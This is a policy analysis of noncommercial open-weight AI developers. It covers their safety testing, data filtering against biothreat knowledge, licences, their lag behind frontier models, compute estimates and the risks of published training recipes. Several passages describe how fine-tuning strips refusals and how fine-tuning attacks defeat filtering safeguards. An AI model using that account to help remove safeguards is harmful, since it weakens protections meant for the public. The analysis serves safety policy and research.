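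The company Nous Research treats refusals largely as a defect. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes its models as "neutrally-aligned". The company's test, RefusalBench, gives models higher scores for answering requests that other models usually refuse, except in three categories, including harm to children, where refusing counts as correct. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* claims the best RefusalBench score of any popular model and gives no results from a conventional safety evaluation. The company publishes all the test responses, so others can check its claims. According to VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT*, the company argues that transparency and user control are better than corporate gatekeeping.

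| Model | Safety tests | Refusal training | Data filtering | Licence | Missing from the documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Ten benchmarks, including hazardous knowledge | Yes; large measured effect | Unclear for hazardous subjects | Apache 2.0 | Agent tests among the ten benchmarks |
| K2 Horizon (IFM) | 88 chat test sets and 311 agent tasks | Yes; weak for agents | Unclear for hazardous subjects | Apache 2.0 | Weapons uplift, deception, persuasion, adaptive attackers |
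| Falcon-H1R (TII) | In an appendix | Safety examples in fine-tuning | Quality filters on fine-tuning data | Falcon TII License | Number of safety examples |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative), 2025 report | Toxicity, bias and harmful requests | Yes, with a charter of values | Personal data, toxic text, website opt-outs | Apache 2.0 | Results for version 1.5, which came later |
| Hermes 4.3 (Nous Research) | RefusalBench, which mostly rewards answering | Aims for few refusals | Quality filters in the Hermes 4 recipe | Base model under Apache 2.0 | Any conventional safety evaluation |

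### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Refusal training discourages a model from using knowledge it still has. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, tried to stop models from acquiring the knowledge at all.

The researchers filtered the pretraining data in two steps. They first searched it for terms associated with biological threats, which takes little computation but also flags a lot of harmless biology. They then used a small language model to classify the flagged documents and removed those it labeled hazardous. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

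The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. Safeguards that developers add in post-training have usually failed within a few dozen steps of such an attack. The filtered models substantially resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier methods could withstand.

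An attacker with more resources might still succeed, since the largest attack used 300 million tokens, only about 0.05% of the amount in the original training run. But the attacker has to find a large body of suitable text, and some people who could assemble it would not need the model's help. Removing refusals takes far less data and no knowledge of biology.

The main remaining limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone pastes into the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Adding a post-training safeguard helped, but none of the combinations they tried resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The experiment also measured knowledge through test questions, which are only a rough guide to whether a model would help someone carry out an attack. Much larger models might work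 out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science.

Filtering works better against some dangers than others. Biological weapons depend partly on specialised knowledge that most users never need. Ordinary programmers need much of the knowledge a cyberattacker needs, so filtering it out would probably make the model less useful. Filtering would also do little against harassment or fraud, which take little special knowledge.

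Filtering is attractive to a nonprofit or university because it costs little and requires no control over users. But the developer has to do it before pretraining, so it is not an option for AI Singapore and Nous Research, which start from other organisations' models. It is unclear whether Ai2, IFM or the Swiss universities have applied a comparable filter to a flagship model.

### Licences and conditions of access

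BigScience tried to control the use of BLOOM through copyright law. Its Responsible AI License gives people permission to use the model on condition that they do not use it to break the law, exploit minors, impersonate people, spread falsehoods to harm others, provide medical advice or make fully automated decisions that affect someone's legal rights. Anyone who passes on the model, or a model derived from it, must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

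TII takes a similar approach, releasing Falcon-H1R under the "Falcon TII License", according to City AM's *TII Launches Falcon Reasoning*. TII's Falcon licences build on Apache 2.0 and add an acceptable-use policy with a shorter list of prohibitions, which TII can revise. The City AM text calls the model open source, but the usual definition, from the Open Source Initiative, does not allow a licence to exclude particular uses.

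These licence conditions influence people who care about obeying them. A hospital's lawyers would see that BLOOM's licence rules out medical advice and choose another model. A licence also gives the developer grounds to ask a hosting site to remove a derivative that breaks the rules. But someone planning a serious crime has little reason to worry about a copyright claim, and the developer can't see what people do with a private copy. Even if it found a violation, it would have to identify the user and go to court, usually after the harm was done.

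Apache 2.0, the licence for Olmo 3, K2 Horizon and the first Apertus, does not restrict how the models are used. People who redistribute a model must keep the copyright notices and state which files they have changed. Someone could train K2 Horizon to stop refusing requests and publish the result without breaching the licence. The licence therefore does not require users to follow the K2 Team's recommendation to keep a human in charge of consequential actions.

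Developers can also make people apply for access. The Swiss team asked those who downloaded the first Apertus from Hugging Face to give contact details and accept a use policy. This creates a record of those users, which would help if the team later had to warn them of a fault. But the Apache 2.0 license allows any of them to post a copy elsewhere without the form.

None of the five developers in the table is known to have staged a release for safety reasons, for example by giving a few outside testers early access. A staged release meant to catch dangers would hold back the most capable version until last. IFM did release K2 Horizon in stages, but it published the finished flagship first and promised the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code for later.

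### What remains after someone retrains the weights

Refusals are the easiest safeguard to remove. Users of fully open models can start from a checkpoint that has never had refusal training, and users of other models can fine-tune the refusals away. A small company can also retrain a model's whole style of answering. Teknium and colleagues report that the main training of their 14-billion-parameter Hermes 4 took 4,454 chip-hours, or about a day on the 192 Nvidia B200 chips they had. The 405-billion-parameter version needed the equivalent of about 15 days. Both figures cover several million training samples on many subjects, so removing refusals alone would take much less computing.

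People can also weaken refusals by accident. Ai2's later training stages made Olmo 3 less safe than it was after the first round of fine-tuning, even though Ai2 was running safety tests as it went. A company that adapts the model for customer service may not run any safety tests. Each adapted version needs its own tests, and the original developer has no practical way to run them.

Filtering pretraining data gives the most durable protection of the methods described here, within the limits that O'Brien and colleagues found. It also protects the versions that other people make, because adapting a model for translation or customer service will rarely reintroduce the removed material. A licence condition also applies to later users, but only as a legal duty.

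Other safeguards, such as screening requests and closing accounts, depend on whoever runs the model. According to its *Olmo 3* announcement, Ai2 offers the models on its own Playground site, through other companies' paid services, and for download. Ai2 can apply these safeguards on the Playground and ask its partners to do the same.

Several developers rely on these outside operators. At the first release, the Swiss team advised organisations running Apertus to check every six months for an output filter that would block personal data people had asked to have deleted. The K2 Team recommends that operators restrict an agent's access to files and its authority to run code. A cloud company with business customers may well follow that advice, but a hobbyist who finds the restrictions inconvenient can turn them off without IFM knowing.

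## How far behind the frontier are their models, and does the gap matter?

K2 Horizon appears to be the most capable model that any noncommercial developer has released. By IFM's own figures, its flagship competes with good open-weight models from companies. Independent tests in November 2026 found it well behind the best of them, and Ai2's largest model is even further behind. If these developers trail the companies that also publish weights, their releases may add little danger, and a safety agreement could perhaps leave them out for now.

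### IFM's own results

The table gives some of the scores from the technical report *K2-Horizon*, in per cent. IFM ran its own tests of K2 Horizon. For the models it chose for comparison, it used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and ran its own tests where Artificial Analysis had no score. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8 are open-weight models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba, and GPT-5.6 Luna is a closed model from OpenAI.

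| Test | Subject | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 70.2 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | Tasks with software tools | 65.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro, no internet | Software engineering | 42.6 | 46.7 | 48.8 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 87.3 | 89.5 | 91.1 | 90.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert questions in many fields | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.5 | 33.9 |
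| CritPt | Research-level physics | 8.6 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 5.4 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | Recall of facts | 23.0 | 24.3 | 42.7 | 15.6 |

GLM-5.2 scored higher than K2 Horizon on 14 of the 17 tests for which IFM gives both scores, though many of the margins are small. The widest margin is in research-level physics, where K2 Horizon scored 8.6% and both GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 21%. K2 Horizon is strongest at work with software tools. It beat Nemotron 3 Ultra, a larger open model from Nvidia, on all 17 tests they had in common, so companies are not always ahead of IFM.

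In one of the tests, GDPval-AA, models produce real office work, and judges compare the results in pairs without knowing which model made which. These comparisons give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. K2 Horizon scored 1,441 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1,584. By the usual Elo formula, that 143-point gap means judges would prefer K2 Horizon's work in about 31% of direct comparisons (1 / (1 + 10^(143/400))).

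IFM's choice of rivals makes its flagship look better than it would against the strongest models. IFM left out Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which ranked first among open models and third overall on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The K2 Team knew about Kimi K3, because it used the model to generate training data. IFM also left out the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Artificial Analysis (2026) placed ahead of Kimi K3 in July, within a point of each other.

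Leaving Qwen3.8 27B out of the flagship's comparisons is more awkward. The K2 Team compares it only with K2 Horizon's 32-billion-parameter sibling, which the Qwen model beats easily on most tests. But the Qwen model also beats the 375-billion-parameter flagship on six of the nine tests for which the technical report has both scores, with less than a tenth as many weights.

### Independent scores

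Artificial Analysis has since run its own tests of K2 Horizon. Its intelligence index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and factual knowledge. K2 Horizon scored 18 in *开放权重模型比较*, the company's mid-November 2026 comparison of open-weight models. Models that scored higher included Moonshot's newest, Kimi K3.1 Pro (46), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (33), GLM-5.3 (32) and Mistral Large 4 (26). Qwen3.8 27B was again slightly ahead of K2 Horizon, with 20. K2 Horizon tied with Reflection's Beam 1.0 and beat a smaller Nvidia model. Of the eleven models compared, only K2 Horizon came from a noncommercial developer.

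Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* had given the same model a score of 31. The company then moved to a harder version of its index, so the 31 can't be compared with the later score of 18. On the older version, K2 Horizon was well above the median for open models with more than 150 billion weights, which was 18.

These results support IFM's claim to have built a strong open model, but give much less support to its description of the model as frontier-class. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, a separate ranking from the same month, lists twelve high-scoring entries, all from companies.

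### Olmo, Apertus and Falcon

When Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, it said the 32-billion-parameter Think version was narrowing the gap to the best open-weight models of similar size, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, with roughly a sixth of the training tokens. Ai2 then continued reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the graded results, for another 21 days on 224 graphics processors. According to the *Olmo 3* announcement, the resulting Olmo 3.1 gained more than 20 points on a test of following instructions and more than 5 on competition mathematics.

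Olmo 3.1 remains far below current models. LLMBase's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think*, a page that republishes scores from Artificial Analysis, lists 59.1% on GPQA Diamond, 6.0% on Humanity's Last Exam and zero on a hard set of command-line tasks. By IFM's figures, even the 3.7-billion-parameter K2 Horizon does better on the first two, with 68.9% and 14.0%. K2 Horizon came out nine months later, so the gap reflects the pace of the field as much as Ai2's work.

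Less evidence is available for the Swiss and Emirati models. Artificial Analysis gives Apertus 70B and Olmo 3.1 32B its joint top openness score, 89 out of 100, but neither has a score on its current intelligence index. English-language tests would also miss part of what the Swiss team was trying to do, since about 40% of Apertus's training text is in other languages. TII's recent Falcon models are small and specialised, and a first place on an Arabic leaderboard doesn't show how far they are from the frontier.

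### The lag in months

A gap in test scores is easier to interpret when expressed as a length of time. One way to convert it is to find how long ago a leading model first reached the trailing model's current score. Another is to divide the gap in points by the rate at which leading models have been improving. Both methods give rough estimates, which vary from test to test.

Open models in general are only a short way behind the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, a rating of 1,856. The leader, a closed model called Claude Opus 5.5, was released in September and rated 1,866. Each rating has a margin of error of more than 25 points, so Kimi effectively matched the leader about a month later. DeepSeek's October model scored 1,746, slightly above the 1,730 of Claude Opus 5, released in July, so it lagged by about three months.

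Open models may do especially well on office work. On the broader index, the best of them were three to six points behind the leading closed models in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Kimi K3 was three points behind Claude Fable 5 in July. On either measure, the companies that publish weights are close enough to the frontier to be the main source of capable open models.

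K2 Horizon's lag is longer. It scored 32.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, 9.3 points below Claude Sonnet 5, which had the best score in IFM's table (41.3%). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that frontier models had gained 30 percentage points on the exam in a year, or 2.5 points a month. At that pace, K2 Horizon is slightly less than four months behind Sonnet 5. But Sonnet 5 was not the strongest closed model when K2 Horizon came out, so its lag behind the frontier is probably longer than four months.

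Comparison with an older open model gives a rough upper limit on IFM's lag. InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025) reported in November that Moonshot claimed 60.2% for Kimi K2 Thinking on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. IFM's K2 Horizon reached 72.8% ten months later. If Kimi K2 Thinking was the best open model at this task at the time, IFM was less than ten months behind the open leaders. However, the two developers may have used different settings, and IFM's method of clearing old material from the model's working memory can raise the score.

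If we add the one to three months by which open models trail closed ones, K2 Horizon was probably four months to a year behind the best closed models at its release. The independent scores suggest the gap was at the longer end of that range. Olmo 3.1 scores 35.3 points below Sonnet 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a gap of about 14 months at the same pace. Part of that gap is due to age, since Olmo 3.1 dates from December 2025 and Ai2 appears not to have released a larger general model since.

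The lag also grows between releases. IFM released K2 Horizon about nine months after its previous large model, while Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro three months after Kimi K3. A regulator who measured the gap on the day of a noncommercial release would therefore see it at its smallest.

### Whether computing power holds them back

The formula from the first section, six times the active parameters times the training tokens, gives a rough idea of how much computing power these developers can obtain. The flagship K2 Horizon has 23.6 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and another 1.9 trillion in mid-training, a later stage with longer and more carefully chosen documents. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (23.6 × 10^9) × (17.0 × 10^12), or 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

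Four of the smaller models in the flagship's family were trained on 22 trillion tokens, but using that number for the flagship would overstate its training compute by about 30%. The estimate also depends on which parameters are counted. vLLM's *IFM/K2-Horizon-375B* gives 26.67 billion active parameters, including the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back. Using that figure would raise the estimate to about 2.7 × 10^24 operations.

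| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2 | 32 billion | 5.7 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | IFM | 23.6 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| K2 Horizon 32B | IFM | 32.2 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| K2-V2 | IFM | 70 billion | 12.25 trillion (pretraining) | 5.1 × 10^24 |
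| Apertus 70B | Swiss AI Initiative | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |

The Olmo figure adds up the three training sets listed in European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo*. The Apertus figure uses the 15 trillion tokens the Swiss team reported for its first release. None of the estimates includes reinforcement learning, trial runs or training that the developers discarded. IFM also used additional computing to generate about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for its pretraining data. Even so, every model in the table used at most a fifteenth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's and New York's laws.

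IFM and the Swiss universities have matched the computing that a leading Chinese company put into its main model of 2025, but matching the next generation may be harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro activates 104 billion parameters for each token, so even if it were trained on the same number of tokens as K2 Horizon, it would need more than four times as much computing.

Computing alone does not explain the scores, though. IFM used less than half as much computing on the K2 Horizon flagship as on pretraining *K2-V2*, its model from the year before. Apertus 70B took more than twice as much as the flagship. The 32-billion-parameter K2 Horizon took nearly twice as much as the larger flagship but scores lower on most tests. Much of the difference in scores comes from model design, the choice of data and training after pretraining.

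### Building on company models

Small teams can catch up more cheaply by starting from a company's model. In December 2026 Ai2 published DR Tulu 2, a research agent that searches the web repeatedly and writes an answer from what it finds. It has only 4 billion parameters and appears to start from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, in which case Alibaba paid for the pretraining.

Ai2 contributed the practice material. Agents of this kind usually learn by searching the live web, and a single training run can involve about 10 million queries. Ai2 collected the pages beforehand and built a simulated search engine around them. According to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, this cut the search fees in its experiments from $4,548 to $17.52 and the average wait for search results from 186 seconds to 0.8. The savings let the team use longer exercises, with up to 150 tool uses per attempt.

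In Ai2's own tests, DR Tulu 2 was the best open research agent on nine of ten benchmarks. On average, it beat the strongest earlier open agent by 9.7 points and an agent built on a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model by more than 8. This shows how far a small team can get on one kind of task, but not that DR Tulu 2 rivals the best general models. Ai2 claims the record only among open agents.

IFM trained K2 Horizon from scratch, but it also relied on company models. In the last stage of training, the flagship learned from demonstrations that the K2 Team had produced mainly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3. This is called distillation, in which a weaker model learns to imitate a stronger model's record of working through a task. The flagship's pass rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 37.8% before post-training to 70.2% after it. Reinforcement learning also contributed to that rise,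 so the companies' models don't account for all of it.

Distillation shortens the lag but does not remove it, because a developer can learn from Kimi K3 only after Moonshot has released it, and by then Moonshot is working on its successor. A noncommercial developer could still surpass the models it distills from on a task where a computer can check the answers, because reinforcement learning does not need a better model to imitate. Ai2 found that as few as 100 questions were enough to improve an agent on a new research task. If the same holds for a dangerous task with checkable results, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, a small team could make a modest general model highly capable at that one task.

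### Does a trailing release add any risk?

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what available models and tools already allow. Under the formula given earlier, a new open model adds harm only if it is more capable than the best one attackers can already get. K2 Horizon scored 18 on the November index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, so K2 Horizon appears to add no marginal risk, because an attacker who wants the most capable open model will not choose it.

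Attackers may not be able to run the most capable model, however. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. The files for the K2 Horizon flagship take up 758 gigabytes and fit on a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has 552 billion weights and scores 33, would also fit on that server, so anyone who has one can already run a better model than the K2 Horizon flagship.

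The objection is more serious for IFM's small models. The 7-billion-parameter K2 Horizon solved 72.4% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified in IFM's tests, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B solved 50.8%. K2 Horizon's files take up 18 gigabytes, so it can run on a good laptop, where no hosting company can see how it is being used. A noncommercial developer may already have moved the open frontier for small models, which is a concern if such models matter to attackers.

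Even here, company models reduce the difference. People can compress weights to about half a byte each with some loss of accuracy, which would shrink Qwen3.8 27B to roughly 14 gigabytes. It would run more slowly than IFM's K2 Horizon 7B but fit in the same laptop, and it is much better at command-line work. Before compression, it scored 79.8% on Terminal-Bench, against 44.6% for IFM's model. The advantage of IFM's small models is therefore clearest on phones and cheap computers, which few people planning a serious attack would have to rely on.

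The marginal-risk argument also depends on comparing models at the dangerous task itself. A general index combines office work, physics and coding, but a model that is mediocre overall might be unusually good at one dangerous task, as DR Tulu 2 is at a harmless one. For biological weapons, the comparison would require testing how much K2 Horizon and its better-known rivals help an attacker, and IFM left weapons out of its safety tests. The general scores make it reasonable to infer that K2 Horizon adds little risk, but nobody appears to have measured it.

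### If companies stopped publishing weights

The opposing argument is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, whether or not someone else has released a better one. If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer should not publish it, even if another developer has already made the mistake of releasing one that can. On this view, K2 Horizon needs the same tests as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

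This rule avoids the problem of a moving baseline. It is less convincing as a description of harm, because withholding a weaker model does not hinder attackers who already have a better one. The testing also costs money that a small nonprofit could spend on something else. The rule makes the most difference when a developer cannot be sure that its model is weaker in the relevant field, as is the case for IFM with weapons.

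The case for testing absolute capability gets stronger over time. On SWE-bench Verified, IFM's 7-billion-parameter model slightly exceeded the 71.3% that Moonshot had claimed ten months earlier for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion weights. On BrowseComp, it came within about a point of the larger model. The developers used their own settings, and a small model usually remembers fewer facts, so the two models are not equal overall. But a noncommercial developer can evidently bring some abilities of a very large model to a laptop within a year, and the same might happen with a dangerous ability.

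If companies agreed to stop publishing the weights of their most capable models, the copies already in circulation would remain, so the open frontier would stay at the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A noncommercial developer that trained its own models would have to pass that level to add to the capabilities already openly available. IFM would probably take most of a year or longer to do this, because it would need more computing power and would soon run out of stronger open models to learn from.

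A noncommercial developer could move the frontier much sooner by improving Kimi K3.1 Pro, if the licence allowed that. Post-training the K2 Horizon flagship took 13.3 days. A much larger model would need more time or more chips, which most university groups could not afford but a state-funded institute might. An agreement among companies would therefore gain some time before other developers replaced them, and how much would depend on the strength of the last company release.

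Noncommercial developers would therefore matter more to a safety agreement if it succeeded than they do now. While Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba keep publishing better models, exempting Ai2, the Swiss universities or even IFM adds little to the general capability of openly available models. Once those three companies stopped releasing their strongest models, the same exemption could undo much of what the agreement had achieved. Negotiators would have to settle the terms for noncommercial developers before then, while these developers are still behind and have less to give up.

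Comparing weights alone may also understate what a fully open release contributes, because IFM's and Ai2's training data and recipes are still useful even if a company's weights are better.

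## What do published data and training recipes give away that weights alone do not?

Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can run it and retrain it, but the weights don't show which texts the model learned from, in what order, or which of Moonshot's experiments failed. Developers of fully open models publish most of this information along with the weights. In its *Olmo 3* announcement, Ai2 uses the term "model flow" for every stage, checkpoint, dataset and piece of software needed to make or change the model. A team with the model flow can train its own model, perhaps a larger one.

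### What a fully open release contains

According to the technical report *Olmo 3*, Ai2 published the corpus, which is the text that the model learns from in pretraining. The release includes the training mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens and the pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens from which it was drawn. Another team can use this data without having to download web crawls, extract the text and remove the duplicates. Ai2 also offers a sample of 150 billion tokens for teams with little computing power.

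Much of K2 Horizon's corpus is synthetic, so a second team that reuses it also saves the computing IFM spent generating text. For example, the K2 Team produced about 800 billion tokens of worked mathematics with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. At two operations per weight for each token, this took roughly 2 × (32 × 10^9) × (800 × 10^9), or 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 2% of the computing used to train the flagship, though chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text.

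Published filtering code lets other teams repeat the cleaning on newer web pages. According to *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team scored 7.75 billion documents with three classifiers and ranked each document by its best score. Only 980 billion of the 6.75 trillion tokens reached the top tier. A team with the code and thresholds doesn't need to work out for itself what counts as good training text.

The developer must then choose a data mixture, the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and so on. The K2 Team compared three mixtures by training 33 small models on each and predicting how a large model would score. In test runs with 1.5 billion parameters, a mixture heavy in worked answers to instructions averaged 40.5 on 13 benchmarks, and one heavy in web text averaged 36.6. For a model of about 31 billion parameters, the team predicted a higher score from the web-heavy mixture, 57.4 against 55.1,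 and IFM chose that mixture.

A second team can skip those 99 small runs, which together took at most about 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP if each is counted as being as large as the largest. That is again about 2% of the flagship's training compute. The greater benefit is avoiding an expensive full-scale run on a mixture that only suits small models. But IFM reports no large model trained on the instruction-heavy mixture, so nobody has tested the prediction directly, and the expected gain is only about two points.

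Checkpoints save far more computing, because a checkpoint is already a trained model. Ai2 took about 56 days to make Olmo 3 Think 32B on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. About 47 of those days were spent on the base model. A team that starts from the base model can skip that training, and one that wants to change an intermediate stage can start from an earlier checkpoint. Companies often publish base models too, although Alibaba did not release one for Qwen3 32B.

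The post-training data for Olmo 3 consists of model answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and practice problems. Other teams can use it without collecting prompts or running a stronger model to answer them. They can also copy the settings that worked. Ai2 tried four learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) in the first stage of post-training, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that comparison cost about $74,000.

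Reward design determines what counts as success in reinforcement learning. For mathematics, a program can compare the model's answer with the known one, and for code it can run tests. Conversation is harder to check this way, so Ai2 has another model score the answers. A team that reuses a published reward design saves the work of building these checks and finding the loopholes that a model learns to exploit.

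IFM built its flagship by training five versions for different kinds of work, such as search and tool use, and then merging their weights. It also published a method for getting better demonstrations from a model than the model could produce alone. When the model failed a task, an "advisor" with access to the solution and hidden tests added hints to its reasoning without revealing the answer. This raised the share of tasks with a successful attempt from 54% to 73%. The method could help a team that trains on demonstrations from a company's model to get past that model's limits.

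Infrastructure code saves engineering time. Ai2's training software ran its chips at about 41% of their theoretical speed for the 32-billion-parameter model, and Ai2 says improvements to its reinforcement learning software made that stage four times faster. Training logs also help because they show what went wrong. While IFM was pretraining its flagship model, its system restarted more than forty times from the same checkpoint, and the errors shot up again each time. The run got past that point only after a restart from an earlier checkpoint. Another team with the same problem would know to try an earlier checkpoint sooner.

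### What IFM has actually released

People could not download some of the training data that IFM announced in September 2026. On 3 September, its founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters, in a story carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, that the K2 Horizon release included training data, code, methods and intermediate checkpoints. The next day, a reviewer for the German site KIberblick tried the dataset links on the model cards. The reviewer reports in *K2 Horizon* (2026) that the pretraining and mid-training datasets returned an access error and did not appear among IFM's 17 public datasets.

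The model cards were also inconsistent. The card for the 7-billion-parameter model described the data and code as public, while the flagship's card said they would be released later. IFM's *K2-Horizon-32B-Stage1-FP8* shows that the 32-billion-parameter model was released in an interim version, with the final checkpoint still to come.

By November, IFM had delivered most of what it had promised. *K2-Horizon* links to 380 checkpoints, 17 code repositories, logs from 58 training runs and 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data. The data is in five datasets, whose names differ from the two the reviewer had tried. Anyone can browse the largest, Pretrain-Behaviors, on Hugging Face, but its page showed only seven downloads in the previous month.

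| Item | Olmo 3 | K2 Horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | Training mix and larger source pool | Five datasets; multilingual text missing |
| Filtering code | Published | Published |
| Data mixture | Published | Published as shares by category |
| Checkpoints | From every stage | 380, from every stage |
| Mid-training data | Published | Only the code to generate it |
| Post-training data | Published | Only the code to generate it |
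| Reinforcement learning code | Published | Published |
| Training logs | Published | Published |

The missing mid- and post-training data totals 1.17 trillion tokens. Another team can run IFM's code to make similar data, but it would have to pay for the computing and would not get the same text. The K2 Team sent about 5 million requests to an outside search service to find source material for this data.

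IFM does not redistribute its multilingual text either, although much of it came from public collections. It did publish the mid-training and fine-tuning data for its previous model, *K2-V2*, so K2 Horizon is less open in this respect. Nobody outside IFM can exactly reproduce K2 Horizon's whole training run.

### The copies of GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model of 2019, is the best-known test of whether withholding weights works. On 14 February OpenAI published a paper about the model and released a smaller version with 124 million parameters. It held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce misleading text. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November.

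The paper disclosed much of the method, including the architecture and how OpenAI had chosen the training text, which came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. OpenAI did not publish the text itself or the training code.

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded EleutherAI, announced that he had trained a model the same size as the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. After talking to people at OpenAI, he initially decided not to release it. His copy was weaker than the original, and he could not find out why. A published recipe would probably have helped him find the mistake.

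OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy. They estimated that the cloud computing cost about $50,000, and they reported results similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried. They had adapted the code of Grover, a model from the University of Washington and Ai2, and used OpenWebText, a reconstruction of OpenAI's text collection.

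Withholding the full GPT-2 therefore kept a comparable model off the public internet for about six months. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so the episode shows how quickly copies can appear but offers little evidence of how much harm a more dangerous copy would do.

Copying GPT-2 has since become routine. Researchers at Stanford trained ten copies of its two smaller sizes on OpenWebText, each from a different random starting point. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses some of these copies to study how models learn language. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published code that trained a full-sized GPT-2 in a day on eight H100 chips for $672. That is less than 2% of the Brown graduates' estimate, because chips and software had both improved.

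GPT-3 took longer to copy. OpenAI introduced the 175-billion-parameter model in 2020, sold access to it and never released the weights. EleutherAI responded by publishing the Pile, 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, on the last day of 2020. In March 2021 it released GPT-Neo, whose largest version had 2.7 billion parameters, about a sixty-fifth of GPT-3's size. GPT-J followed in June with 6 billion parameters and performed about as well as the GPT-3 version of that size.

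Open models the size of GPT-3 did not appear until 2022. Meta gave researchers access to OPT-175B in May, and BigScience released BLOOM in July. BigScience needed French public computer time worth an estimated €3 million. The cost of computing was probably the main reason for the delay, since OpenAI had described GPT-3's design in detail and the Pile dataset had been public for more than a year.

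### Whether recipes undermine a decision to withhold weights

A company that withholds its weights can't stop another team from training an equivalent model. That team needs a working method and enough computing power for the final training run. If the weights are published, it needs neither, while a published recipe saves it most of the experiments needed to find a method. On this comparison, publishing weights looks more dangerous than publishing a recipe.

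A published recipe can improve every later model, whereas a set of weights has a fixed level of ability. Suppose a new method gets e times as much out of each operation. A team that can afford C FLOP can then train a model that would previously have taken e × C. If Ai2's fourfold speedup works equally well elsewhere, any developer that adopts the software can do four times as much reinforcement learning for the same money, whether or not it has signed a safety pledge. C also grows as chips get cheaper, and the total gain is the product of the two improvements.

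The usual reply is that most teams lack computing power, not knowledge, and Ai2's own work supports this. The reinforcement learning that turned Olmo 3 Think into Olmo 3.1 Think would cost about $226,000 at $2 per chip-hour, even though it mainly continued an existing run. A university could have the complete recipe and still be unable to afford this training, let alone that of a frontier model.

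But a shortage of chips only delays a copy, because the cost of computing falls. The cost of reproducing GPT-2 fell from $50,000 to $672 in five years. The shortage also affects some developers much more than others. A state-funded institute or cloud company with thousands of chips but little experience of training large models would gain the most from a good recipe. Recipes are therefore a more serious concern when chips are plentiful.

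Another reply is that the most capable companies keep their methods secret. According to CNA, OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose the data or techniques behind their models. Following the Olmo 3 recipe exactly produces Olmo 3, which is much less capable than those companies' models. Ai2 can reveal general methods that also work at a larger scale, but it can't reveal a company's unpublished improvements.

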